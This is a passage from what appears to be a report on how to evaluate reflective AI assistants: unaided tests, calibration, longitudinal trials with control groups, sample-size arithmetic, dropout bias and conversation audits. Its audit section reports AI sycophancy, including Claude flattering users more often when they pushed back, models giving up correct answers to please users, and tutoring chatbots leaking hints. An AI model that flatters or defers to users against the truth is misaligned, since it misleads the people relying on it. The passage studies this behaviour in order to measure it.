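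This table is encouraging for reflective assistants, since people who used the AI to understand the code scored about as well as those who had no AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers. An experiment that randomly assigned some people to ask only conceptual questions would be more convincing.

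AI help doesn't always lower unaided scores. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises several trials with better results. After a week of revision, medical students with ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an unaided orthopaedics exam than those with ordinary internet resources. Dental students with ChatGPT and training videos scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than those with only the videos. In another comparison, guided use of AI raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations and unguided use by only 0.09. How people use the assistant seems to matter a lot, and a test of one assistant is weak evidence about others.

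### Keeping AI out of the test

Telling people not to use AI doesn't reliably stop them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings in the next pilot reduced this only to about 25%. The researchers then moved to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording, so they could confirm that people were following the rules.

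Cheating of this kind can reverse a result. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares mathematics questions that AI can easily answer with questions that are harder for it. After ChatGPT came out, students' retention of the easy-for-AI material fell relative to the rest on supervised tests. On unsupervised tests it appeared to rise, and the odds of a correct answer went up by 85%, most likely because students were asking a chatbot for the answers. A company that emails its users a quiz to do at home could easily mistake a chatbot's answers for its users' own understanding.

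A delayed test needs the same care. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) randomly assigned programming students to one of four short lessons on using AI to learn. The students took the first test afterwards at home, with chatbots available, and the delayed test on paper about six weeks later, during a supervised final exam. A supervised paper test is a good way to measure what people have retained, but this one was an optional bonus question, and the students who skipped it may have differed from the rest.

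Delaying the test matters because the better method can look worse at first. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cites experiments by the psychologists Roediger and Karpicke in which people either reread a passage or tried to recall it. Rereading could produce better results on an immediate test, but practising recall led to better retention later. Users of an assistant that makes them recall things could therefore score lower on a same-day test than users of one that explains everything. Bastani and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin tested people only on the same day, and Anthropic acknowledges that its quiz cannot determine the effect on long-term skill.

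### Whether Socratic questions produce transfer

The Socratic tutor in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) responded to students' mistakes with follow-up questions, while other versions only gave explanations. It coached students to a correct answer after 131 of their 206 errors. On the later test, these students scored 9 percentage points higher than the explanation groups on new questions about the skills they had practised. The researchers had predicted no benefit, and the result was only just significant (p = .048). On a harder challenge question, the groups did about equally well.

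The same study shows why a control group is essential. Average scores on a question about a skill not taught during the session rose from 15% before tutoring to 64% afterwards, with similar gains in every group. Students may have learned from the first test or from practising related skills. If the researchers had tested only students who used the Socratic tutor, they could have wrongly attributed this rise to the tutor.

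*When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (Chen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 92 adults practised calculus for an hour in one of three ways. Some only solved problems, some also picked explanations from a menu, and some wrote their own explanations and got feedback from an LLM. The transfer test included problems that lacked the information needed to solve them, and people had to notice this. Those who had written explanations scored about 12 percentage points higher on these problems than those who had only practised (p = .030). The two groups improved about as much overall, although those who wrote explanations had completed an average of 17 practice problems and those who only practised had completed 59.

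However, the marking may have favoured them, since people who have spent an hour writing explanations may simply write better ones. When people only had to pick the right answer from a list, the advantage was smaller and no longer significant. Writing good explanations is useful, but it isn't the same skill as recognising an unsolvable problem, so an evaluator should test with and without written explanations.

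Transfer can also be tested on a new topic. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), students in UK classrooms who got a question wrong received fixed hints, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching, under human supervision. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM had helped students more on the next unit than human tutors alone. Both kinds of tutoring worked better than fixed hints. Because LearnLM was supervised, the result may not apply to an assistant that people use on their own.

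It is also worth testing how people later use ordinary chatbots. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) followed programming students from guided sessions into a course project, where they could use an LLM however they liked. Students who had worked with a Socratic tutor were more likely to ask the LLM questions that helped them understand the problem, while those whose tutor had helped them improve their prompts were more likely to use it to fix errors. This difference had not appeared during the guided sessions, so an evaluation that ended there would have missed it.

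### Measuring overconfidence

An unaided test can also show whether people know how much they have understood. After each answer, the evaluator asks how likely it is to be right, from 0 to 100%. The calibration gap is

calibration gap = average confidence − percentage of answers that are correct.

If a student's average confidence over ten questions is 80% and six answers are right, the student is overconfident by 80 − 60 = 20 points. A negative result would mean underconfidence. The same calculation applies to work done with AI. Fernandes and colleagues found that using AI can improve people's performance and still leave them overconfident.

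Someone who says they are 60% sure of every answer and gets six out of ten right has a gap of zero between confidence and accuracy, but has no idea which four answers are wrong. The evaluator should therefore also check whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. An assistant could also shrink the gap merely by making everyone doubt themselves, so the gap is only useful alongside the test score.

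In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared people's ratings of their own understanding with graded answers. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to an ordinary chatbot or to one of three versions that added friction, meaning extra effort intended to make people think. One asked users to explain its answer in their own words, another presented counterarguments and plausible wrong answers, and the third gave hints instead of solutions. Everyone used their assigned chatbot to learn about an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins.

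On the concept task, people with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who had to explain things back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36. If a rating of 1 counts as 0% and 5 as 100%, ratings exceeded scores by about 28 percentage points in the first group and 4 in the second. This conversion is rough, because someone who rates their understanding at 4 is not predicting that they will be right 75% of the time. The difference in scores between the two groups could also be due to chance (p = .073 after correction for multiple comparisons).

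The clearest result was on the puzzle, where people with the hint-giving version did much better than those with the ordinary chatbot (d = 1.14, p = .002) and did not report a significantly heavier workload. This suggests that friction doesn't have to make an assistant exhausting to use. However, the three versions with friction also gave shorter answers and offered summaries and quizzes, which the ordinary chatbot lacked. Any of these differences might have helped.

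The study is also a weak test of what people could do alone. Eleftheriou and colleagues tested them right after each task and don't describe closing the chat first. There was no group without AI, so even the best version may have been no better than using no AI.

### When a follow-up question reveals more

A written test can underestimate people who understand something but explain it badly the first time. DiCerbo's *Exploring How to Improve Assessment with AI* describes how Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, tried to correct for this. In its "Explain Your Thinking" feature, students answer an ordinary question and then discuss their answer with an AI, which might ask what the answer shows about the problem.

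Khan Academy examined 220 conversations about an algebra question and 296 about a geometry question. In algebra, 20.0% of students showed understanding by the end of the conversation but not in their first answer. In geometry, 36.1% did. DiCerbo takes this as a sign that the conversations reveal understanding that a single answer would miss.

Some students may instead have worked it out during the conversation, with or without help. Chatbots tend to give hints, so Khan Academy tested a safeguard that made the AI criticise its own reply before sending it. In 176 cases where a hint was especially likely, the AI gave an inappropriate hint 65.9% of the time without the safeguard and 6.1% with it. But even a reply without a hint can help, because a student who hears "Why?" may guess that the first answer was wrong.

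An evaluator could separate the two explanations by giving everyone a new problem after the conversation, with no follow-up questions. Comparing their scores with those of students who had no conversation would show whether the conversation had taught them something. For a reflective assistant, the evaluator could also usefully score the first answer in the conversation separately from the final one, to distinguish what users can explain on their own from what they can explain when someone asks follow-up questions.

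### Questions without an answer key

An evaluator can test how well a user understands a choice between two careers, even though no one can mark the choice itself as correct. In a disagreement about values, the evaluator can ask the user to state the other side's view well enough that its supporters would accept it as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan called this the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it apart from a human.

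Suppose Maya wants to ban cars from her town centre and has discussed it with an assistant. The next day, without the assistant, she writes the case against the ban as if she believed it. An evaluator mixes her text with texts by real opponents of the ban and asks other opponents which ones are sincere. If they judge hers sincere 70% of the time and the real ones 75% of the time, she has come close to passing as an opponent. If hers gets only 20%, she has probably written a caricature. Comparing assistant users like Maya with people who had no assistant would show whether the conversations helped.

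In a private conflict like Maya's, her brother may be the only person who holds the opposing view. With her permission, he could read her account of why he is angry and say what she got wrong. Similarly, people who turned down a doctorate could judge an applicant's case for turning one down.

A good mimic can pass the test by repeating the right slogans, and judges may reject an argument because it is better than the ones their side usually makes. Maya may also have memorised the assistant's summary of her opponents' view, so the evaluator could ask her about a local dispute she has never discussed with the assistant.

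In a simpler test, people name the best reasons against their own choice and say what would change their mind. Coders who don't know which people used the assistant then count the distinct, relevant reasons. They should ignore padding such as "I might not like it", and they can check for serious omissions against a list from people who have faced the same choice. Running this test the day after a conversation would fill a gap in the laboratory study by Park and colleagues, who counted reasons only while people were writing or chatting.

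Users should get credit for naming objections even if they keep their original view, because rewarding changes of mind would penalise people who were right from the start. Someone who can list five good reasons against a doctorate and still wants one may have made an excellent decision.

Measures of wise reasoning are broader. In research by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and others, wise reasoning includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering how a situation might change, taking other people's perspectives into account, and looking for a compromise. Coders can rate these in what people say or write about a conflict. "My manager never listens" would score low, while "I've only heard one side of why she refused" would score higher for recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Researchers also use questionnaires about how people thought through an event, which are quicker,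 but people may not describe their own thinking accurately.

Evidence from AI conversations covers only part of this. Ibrahim and colleagues measured intellectual humility and perspective-taking, and Cheng and colleagues looked for apologies in people's letters, but both teams were studying the effects of sycophancy. Their results don't show whether an assistant that asks good questions makes people reason more wisely about their next conflict without its help.

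### What unaided tests can miss

An evaluator can write ten questions about probability in an afternoon, but testing whether someone has come to terms with a divorce is much harder. If a company releases whichever version gets the best test scores, its assistant may drift towards discussing subjects with clear answers and teaching people to produce lists of objections. Tests may also miss some of the most valuable results of reflection, such as a question that someone keeps thinking about for years.

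Testing also changes the people being tested. Roediger and Karpicke found that trying to remember something helps people retain it, and asking people every week for reasons against their plans may teach them to look for such reasons. Giving the control group the same tests makes the comparison fairer, but both groups will then do better than users who aren't tested. The evaluator can check the size of this effect by letting a random half of each group skip the initial test and comparing their final scores with those of the other half.

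Finally, some users reasonably want lasting support. Someone with a poor memory may want an assistant to remind them of their reasons at each decision, just as other people rely on a calendar. Others may simply prefer to think things through in conversation and not want to learn to do it alone. For these users, it makes more sense to test how well they decide with the assistant, and a low unaided score isn't a failure. The test should include some cases in which the assistant is wrong, because people who plan to keep using it still need to notice when it misleads them.

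## Following users over weeks and months

Most of the unaided tests described so far took place on the day people used the assistant or soon afterwards. A user who explains a decision well at that point may forget the reasons before they have to act on them. To find out whether understanding lasts, an evaluator has to randomly assign people to groups and follow them for weeks or months.

### What a single session can't show

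Some effects take time because people need an opportunity to act. Someone who plans to ask their manager for shorter hours can't do it during a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot.

Other effects change as people get used to the product. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, list several that a one-off study can miss. Excitement about a new tool may wear off, and so may a placebo effect, in which people feel helped because they expect to be. People also learn how to use the tool, adapt it to purposes its designers never considered, and often abandon it. The list comes from a workshop proposal rather than new data, but it fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that the appeal of their warmest chatbots faded over a month.

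Reflective assistants have two further problems that develop slowly. Users may get used to the questions and answer them without thinking, or become dependent and reflect only when the assistant prompts them. According to de Jong, most studies of prompts that encourage people to think critically about AI suggestions have lasted a single session. De Jong asks how much long-term evidence should be enough to deploy such prompts or to decide against them. The answer surely depends on how serious a mistake would be. A company can easily withdraw a journaling prompt that has stopped working, but a doctor who trained for three years with an assistant's questions would struggle to make up the practice they missed.

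An evaluator should measure the same outcomes before people start, soon after, and again months later, because a novelty effect fades with time, while a skill that needs practice may not show up in the first week. The assistant should also stay the same throughout. If the company replaces the underlying model in week five, the evaluator can't tell whether later changes in the outcomes came from the users or from the new model.

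### Choosing the control groups

A trial of a reflective assistant needs up to three control groups, because each comparison measures a different effect. In an invented example, everyone makes a plan, and three months later 44% of people with the reflective assistant have carried it out, compared with 30% of those with no support, 42% of those who answered the same questions on a static form, and 37% of those who used an ordinary assistant.

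| Control group | Question the comparison answers | Advantage of the reflective assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No support | Is the assistant better than nothing? | 14 points |
| The same questions on a static form | Does the conversation add anything to the questions? | 2 points |
| An ordinary assistant | Is this assistant better than a chatbot people already have? | 7 points |

A company that ran only the first comparison could truthfully advertise a 14-point gain, although a web page with a few text boxes would have produced 12 of those points.

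The control group that gets no support should still set a goal and answer the surveys, since both can change behaviour on their own. These people will also have access to ChatGPT, so the evaluator should ask whether they used it. If another control group fills in a form, it should take about as long as the conversation with the reflective assistant. If a third uses an ordinary assistant, it should run on the same model as the reflective one, or the comparison may only show that a newer model is better.

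Static forms have done well in such comparisons. In the Pensée study, students who answered questions on a plain form reflected about as deeply as those who answered a chatbot. In the one-week experiment in *Letters from Future Self* (2025), 36 young adults corresponded with an imagined future self about their careers. One group wrote both sides themselves, another exchanged letters with an AI, and the third chatted with it. Exchanging letters with the AI was more engaging, but the overall benefits were similar in all three groups. With about 12 people per group, the study could have detected only very large differences.

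In *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, Wen and Ma (2026) tested 111 Chinese university students. Those with AI guidance gained clarity about their values and a stronger sense of agency, while questionnaire prompts improved wise reasoning. The work is a conference abstract without effect sizes, so it's a reason to include a questionnaire as a control, but not evidence that questionnaires are better.

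### A goal-setting trial with two control groups

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) used two of these control groups in a preregistered trial. They recruited 517 employed adults, mostly in the UK and the US, and asked them to set three career goals for the coming month.

One group typed in their goals without help. Before entering their goals, the second group answered five written prompts about their background, what energised them, their priorities, their constraints, and whether they really wanted each goal or just felt they should. The third group covered similar topics in a conversation with "Leon", a career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. These conversations lasted 22 minutes on average, and people in the questionnaire group had to spend at least 20 minutes on their answers. About two weeks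 later, participants rated their progress by responding to statements such as "I feel like I am on track with my goal plan". The analysis covered 323 people, with between 105 and 111 in each group.

| Average | No support | Questionnaire | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt guided through structured reflection (1 to 7) | 1.85 | 4.13 | 4.45 |
| Felt the process was a two-way conversation (1 to 7) | 1.60 | 1.97 | 5.07 |
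| Willingness to recommend, first session (0 to 10) | 4.73 | 5.47 | 6.83 |
| How specific the goals were (0 to 4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| Progress after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |

People with the coach reported more progress than people with no support (d = 0.33, p = .016), but their advantage over the questionnaire group was small and not significant (d = 0.08). The questionnaire group reported slightly more progress than the group with no support, but this difference was also not significant (d = 0.24, p = .076). The coach may still be somewhat better than the questionnaire, because with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.35.

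A company that relied on recommendations would have reached a much more confident conclusion. Right after the first session, people were considerably more willing to recommend the coach than the questionnaire (d = 0.52), although both groups felt they had done a similar amount of structured reflection. Two weeks later, the difference in recommendations was no longer significant. Among people with the coach, progress barely correlated with the length of the session (0.09) or the number of messages (0.01).

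Schimpf and colleagues think the coach's clearest added value was accountability, the feeling that one must answer for one's progress. Leon asked follow-up questions and invited people to check in later, and its users felt more accountable after the first session than the questionnaire group did (d = 0.43). The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The coach raised felt accountability by 0.51 points compared with the questionnaire, and each extra point of accountability was associated with 0.29 more points of progress. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.15 points of progress (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31).

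The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers randomised who got the coach, not how accountable people felt, and someone who is already determined to reach a goal may both feel more accountable for it and make more progress. Total progress differed between the coach and questionnaire groups by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so there was little extra progress to explain. By the second session, the two groups no longer differed in accountability (d = 0.09). In their written comments, 13% of people with the coach and 18% of people with the questionnaire mentioned accountability as a benefit. A trial that randomly varied whether Leon promised to check in would be a much better test.

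The comparison with no support is also flawed, because 24 of the 105 people in that group had no written goals on record, compared with none in the coach's group. Part of the coach's advantage may come from making sure that people wrote their goals down.

The goals people set with the coach, Leon, were much more specific, which could be a real benefit or mostly a matter of wording. Leon helped formulate the goals, and the Claude model that scored them saw only the final text, so some of the specificity may have come from Leon. More specific goals did not clearly predict more progress once the researchers controlled for accountability.

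The conversations also widened the range of goals people set. About 40% of the goals set with the coach were unrelated to careers, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group and 13% in the group with no support. Many concerned fitness or money. Leon had instructions to follow the user's priorities, so perhaps some people realised that their health mattered more to them than a promotion, or the coach may have let them stray from the task.

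Schimpf and colleagues did not test what people understood about their goals. The closest measure was self-concordance, the degree to which people pursue a goal because they value or enjoy it rather than because of guilt or outside pressure. Self-concordance did not differ between the groups at either session. The trial therefore gives some evidence that the coach helped people get started, but no evidence that it helped them better understand what they wanted.

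### A career-reflection trial in which AI users ended less committed

Serena Soh and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared an AI with a form over ten days. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) describes the trial, which the researchers ran first with 165 students and then with 277 young adults across the United States. Of the 277, 224 completed the trial.

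Participants filled in a survey, reported their mood and outlook for four days, and then spent four days reflecting on their careers. They chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. Half did this in conversation with GPT-4o, and half answered nearly identical questions on a static form. Everyone took another survey at the end and one more a month later. In the larger study, people in both groups wrote about 1,400 words each, so the AI didn't simply get people to write more.

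Daily surveys suggested that people benefited from both formats, but the AI group ended with lower scores than the form group on several measures of commitment. The table gives the differences in the larger study as standardised coefficients (β), which put all outcomes on a common scale. Coefficients below 0.1 are small.

| Outcome | AI group compared with form group |
|---|---|
| Exploring one's plans in depth | −0.08 |
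| Identifying with one's commitments | −0.07 |
| Making career commitments | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers (one month later) | +0.13 |

This result is disappointing by the programme's own standard. Soh describes the aim of the research as guiding young people in "identifying and pursuing best-fit career goals", and the AI group ended up less settled on theirs. But a person can be firmly committed to the wrong career. If the conversations led some people to notice that they were studying law mainly to please their parents, their drop in commitment was a sign that the assistant had helped them.

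The results give some support to each interpretation. People who have started to re-examine a plan might become more flexible and look at more careers a month later, as the AI group did. But they would probably also examine their existing plans more deeply, which the AI group did less. The AI group's lower sense of purpose is also a bad sign, though honest doubt can be unpleasant for a while. When participants in this group wrote about how the study had changed their view of themselves, about two thirds described no change. That is hard to reconcile with widespread re-examination, although nobody analyzed the form group's answers in the same way.

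On balance, the pattern looks more like a modest failure than a hidden success, though the differences are small and a month is a short time to rethink a career. Soh and colleagues suggest that people feel more ownership of what they work out alone. Nepal and colleagues, who later analysed the conversations, suspect that the AI added to users' doubt by repeatedly asking them to decide.

Later measurements could distinguish the two interpretations better.

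| Later measurement | Honest re-examination | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Whose commitment fell | Mostly people who had weak reasons for their plan at the start | People with strong and weak reasons alike |
| Reasons for the doubt | Specific, such as "I disliked both court visits" | Vague, such as "I'm just less sure now" |
| Steps taken since | Visits, applications, talks with people in the field | Few, or the same worries again and again |
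| Commitment after a year | Recovers, often to a different plan | Stays low |

To use the first row, evaluators must collect everyone's reasons before the trial starts and have them rated by coders who don't know who got the AI. The evaluators can then check whether the AI lowered commitment more among people with weak reasons than among those with strong ones. Comparing effects between subgroups like these requires far more people than measuring one overall effect.

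### What people do with their plans

Follow-through is the most obvious behaviour to measure. At the end of a session, each user writes down what they intend to do and by when, and the evaluator asks on that date whether they did it. Where possible, users can show a booking or an application instead of just saying yes.

Follow-through can be a misleading measure for a reflective assistant. Suppose a user, Daniel, plans to apply for a nursing course by January. In November he spends a day with a nurse, finds that he likes helping patients move again more than anything else on the ward, and applies for physiotherapy instead. In a simple count of completed plans, Daniel would be counted as a failure and someone who applied for nursing without further thought as a success.

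The evaluator should therefore sort plans into four groups: carried out, changed for a stated reason, dropped for a stated reason, and forgotten or abandoned without one. Coders who don't know which assistant a person used can judge whether a reason contains new information, as "I got different advice from a nurse" does but "I wasn't feeling it" doesn't. Users can invent reasons afterwards, so it helps to record at the start what would change their minds. Boredom with the ward work is a more credible reason for Daniel to change his plan if he wrote in September that it would make him reconsider.

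People can also raise their follow-through by setting easier goals. An assistant that turns "find a better job" into "update my CV" will probably improve its users' follow-through rate without helping anyone much. The evaluator can address this by asking everyone to name the problem they want to work on before assigning them to groups, then asking months later what has happened with that problem, whatever plan the person made.

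Whether users consult other people is a useful outcome to track because an assistant could either encourage those conversations or replace them. A good question might prompt an applicant to talk to a current doctoral student, or the exchange with the assistant might leave them feeling that they had already talked it over. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues makes the second possibility more credible. The evaluator can ask whom people spoke to, what those people knew about the matter, and whether any of them disagreed, because a count of conversations alone would give a high score to someone who called several friends for reassurance.

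### Whether people still endorse the decision

An evaluator can also go back to users after six months or a year and ask whether they would make the same decision again. Asking whether they would spend as much time with the assistant again helps to detect compulsive use, because people can judge this better when they are no longer absorbed in the conversation. Someone who enjoyed every session may later wish they had spent half those evenings with friends.

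Late endorsement is attractive because it comes from the user's considered judgement rather than their mood at the end of a chat, but hindsight bias makes it easy to misread. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to believe they could have predicted it. An applicant may write in September that they have a 70% chance of enjoying a doctorate, hate it by March, and then remember having had serious doubts all along. If they blame the assistant for not raising those doubts, they may be misremembering the conversation.

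People also tend to judge decisions by their results, so few people who chose a doctorate carefully will say they decided well if it goes wrong. Others talk themselves into liking what they chose, especially if it is hard to reverse. Both tendencies make people's endorsement of a decision a weaker sign of how well they thought it through.

Some of these problems are manageable. If users write down their reasons, main doubts and forecasts when they decide, the evaluator can later compare that record with what they remember. It also helps to ask "Are you glad about how it turned out?" separately from "Given what you knew then, did you think it through well enough?" In a large randomised trial, good and bad luck should be about equal in both groups, so a difference in endorsement is still some evidence about the assistant.

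Randomisation doesn't remove every bias. An assistant that tells users their choice was brave and wise may give them a story to repeat whenever they have regrets. They would then endorse their decisions more often without having made better ones. A user's later endorsement of a decision is therefore most convincing when they can also explain what they would now do differently.

### Taking the assistant away

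The simplest way to find out whether users still need a scaffold is to remove it. De Jong worries that people who reflect only when a system prompts them may not develop the habit themselves. The prompts may even replace the habit they were supposed to protect, leaving users with neither if the tool disappears. De Jong raises this as an open question and presents no new data on it. *Reflective Agency*, based on an analysis of six AI journaling apps and of users' views, similarly concludes that too much automation can erode people's agency.

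To test this, an evaluator could let people use the assistant for two months and then withdraw it from a randomly chosen half. A month later, everyone works on a new dilemma, and coders count how many real alternatives each person considers unprompted. Suppose people in a control group who never had the assistant consider 2.0 alternatives on average. The table shows three possible results for the people who lost the assistant, again with invented numbers.

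| Average after losing the assistant | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | Users have learned to ask themselves the questions |
| 2.0 | Any benefit lasted only while they had the assistant |
| 1.4 | The assistant has replaced a habit they would otherwise have had |

The people who keep the assistant show how much it currently helps. If users consider 3.5 alternatives with the assistant and 2.8 without it, they keep about half of their advantage over the control group when the assistant is removed.

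People who suddenly lose access to the assistant may do worse for a short time, just as people who lose their satnav take a few wrong turns before they start reading road signs. The evaluator should therefore test them in the first days and again several weeks later. Some will switch to another chatbot and may not mention it unless asked. A company shouldn't withdraw the assistant without warning from people who depend on it in a crisis.

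An evaluator can study habituation while people still have the assistant. De Jong cites research in which varying security warnings reduced habituation to them. A trial could give some users the same questions every evening and others a changing set, then compare how much thought goes into their answers in the first and eighth weeks. If answers become less thoughtful only when the questions stay the same, boredom with the wording is the likely cause. If they become less thoughtful in both groups, users may be tired of being questioned at all.

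Averages may hide large differences between people. De Jong describes studies in which making people think before they saw an AI's advice worked best for those who enjoy effortful thinking. Novices may need the assistant's questions while experts find them tedious. A system that adjusts its questions to each person's ability takes away some of their control over their own development. Evaluators should decide before the trial which groups they will compare, or they will be tempted to pick whichever one shows an effect.

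### How many people a trial needs

The required number depends mostly on the smallest difference the evaluator wants to be able to detect. For a comparison of two group averages, the usual approximation is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly finds a difference in one in 20 trials when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of size d. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or about 392 people per group. If 30% of participants drop out, the evaluator has to start with 392 / 0.7 = 560 per group. A trial with a reflective assistant and all three control groups would then need 2,240 people.

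| Difference to detect (d) | People per group at the end | At the start, with 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 90 |
| 0.33 | 144 | 206 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 560 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 2,240 |

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations would put the average user of the assistant ahead of about 58% of the control group, but few published trials could detect it reliably. The goal-setting trial had about 108 people per group, which gives 80% power only for differences of roughly 0.38 or more. If the AI coach's true advantage over the questionnaire were the 0.08 that Schimpf and colleagues observed, they would have needed about 2,450 people per group to detect it. Most companies would reasonably decide not to look for a benefit that small.

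Measuring users at the start can greatly reduce the number of people an evaluator needs to recruit. People who begin with a high score usually end with one, and adjusting for this removes some of the random variation. If the first and last scores correlate at 0.7, the evaluator needs only 51% as many people, or about 200 per group for d = 0.2. The reduction is smaller for outcomes with no natural starting value, such as whether someone carried out a plan. More comparisons require more people. An evaluator who compares the assistant with three control groups and divides the 5% significance threshold by three needs about 523 people per group.

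### Who drops out

Recruiting extra people makes up for the number who drop out, but it doesn't help if the people who leave one group differ from those who leave another. Suppose each group has 50 keen participants, who would score 70 on a final test, and 50 reluctant ones, who would score 50. The assistant has no effect, so both groups should average 60. But its questions annoy the reluctant users, and 30 of them leave, while everyone in the control group stays. The assistant group's average rises to about 64 only because lower scorers left, but the company reports the difference as an improvement.

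Selective dropout may have affected the goal-setting trial. Of the 84 people who abandoned the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, which Schimpf and colleagues attribute to the compulsory 20 minutes. Those who stayed in that group may have been more patient or more motivated, which would make the questionnaire look better than it was. After the first session, people dropped out at similar rates in all three groups.

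In the larger career-reflection study, Nepal and colleagues assigned 138 people to the AI, and 122 of them started a conversation. They analysed results for 107 people at the end of the programme and for 89 a month later. People who had lost interest in career planning may have been less likely to answer the last survey, so the finding about wider exploration is less certain than it looks.

Evaluators should analyze people in their originally assigned groups, report how many left each group and when, and compare those who left with those who stayed. They can also repeat the analysis with pessimistic assumptions about those who left. If the assistant's group still does better when everyone who left it is counted as having made no progress, the result is fairly safe.

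The best protection against bias from dropouts is to keep surveying people after they stop using the assistant, and to pay participants for each survey whether or not they still use it. Some will have left because the assistant's questions were tiresome. Others will have resolved what they were thinking about in the second week, and a trial that loses touch with them will miss some of the people the assistant helped most.

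## Auditing what the assistant does in conversation

A randomised trial can show that an assistant left people worse off than a form did, but evaluators usually have to read the conversations to explain why. In a conversation audit, they check the assistant's transcripts against criteria they wrote in advance and report how often it did each thing, such as praising the user or raising an objection. An audit can't show what the user understood, because someone who types "that makes sense" may have grasped the point or may just want to move on.

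### Writing the criteria

Evaluators first need to describe each behaviour precisely enough for two people to recognise it in the same reply. "Encourages reflection" is too vague. "Raises a doubt that the user hasn't mentioned" is better, though it still leaves borderline cases. If a user says they are worried about money and the assistant asks them to say more, it has followed up on the user's doubt without raising one of its own.

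"Sycophancy" is also too vague to be a criterion, even for specialists. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related topics. Of these, 94.3% agreed that it is a significant problem in current AI systems, but the researchers' ratings of 24 behaviours, from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), varied a lot. A single expert's rating had a reliability of only 0.18 out of 1, although the average of all 106 ratings had a reliability of 0.96.

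On average, the experts rated abandoning a correct answer when the user objects as the most sycophantic behaviour. They also rated unwarranted praise as sycophantic (1.74 on average), but deferential language as close to neutral (0.21). In general, they recognised flattery of the person only when it was explicit, but objected about equally to open and subtle ways of favouring the user's opinion.

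Researchers have mostly studied obvious sycophancy. Of 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that openly gave up a correct answer in favour of the user's error. Only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for their work. Benchmarks that measure different kinds of sycophancy can also rank the same model very differently. SycEval ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered because Gemini gave in to factual objections, while ELEPHANT ranked it the least sycophantic when giving personal advice.

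An audit report should name the behaviours it counted instead of giving one score for sycophancy. For a reflective assistant, the most important behaviour may be an omission, such as never mentioning the objection that the user would least like to hear. Coders can't highlight an omission in a transcript, but they can list the main considerations in a case before they see the assistant's replies, and then mark which ones it left out.

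### Collecting and labelling conversations

A random sample of real conversations shows how common a behaviour is. Prepared messages are better for comparing two versions of an assistant, because each version is tested on the same messages, including some about situations that users rarely bring up. A second language model can also play the user for many turns, but it may not hesitate or lose patience as a person would.

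Short tests can miss problems that appear when users argue. Ye and colleagues cite data from Anthropic in which Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. The pushback may have made Claude more sycophantic, or the two kinds of conversation may have differed from the start.

Next, people label a sample of the conversations, and an LLM judge labels the same sample. Suppose a human coder and the judge each mark about 18% of replies as flattering. If they labelled replies at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 70% of them. They actually agree on 85%, so Cohen's kappa is

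(0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5.

The judge has covered only half the distance between chance and perfect agreement, which is much less impressive than 85% sounds.

Errors do the most damage when a behaviour is rare. Suppose the judge detects 80% of the replies that challenge the user and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 1% of replies really contain a challenge, the judge correctly flags 0.8% of all replies and wrongly flags another 9.9%, so it reports a rate of 10.7%. Evaluators who have estimated both error rates from the human-coded sample can correct the result:

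true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In this case, (0.107 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) gives the correct 1%. But if the evaluators had estimated the false-alarm rate as 9% instead of 10%, the formula would give about 2.4%. For rare behaviours, it is safer to have a person read everything the judge flags and a sample of the rest.

### Checking a career-reflection agent against its instructions

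Nepal and colleagues carried out an unusually thorough audit of this kind. They examined transcripts from the career-reflection trial in which people who talked to GPT-4o ended up slightly less committed to their plans than people who used a form. The transcripts contained 17,930 turns from 185 people. The trial had two parts, which used the same model with different system prompts, so the researchers could also see which behaviours changed with the instructions.

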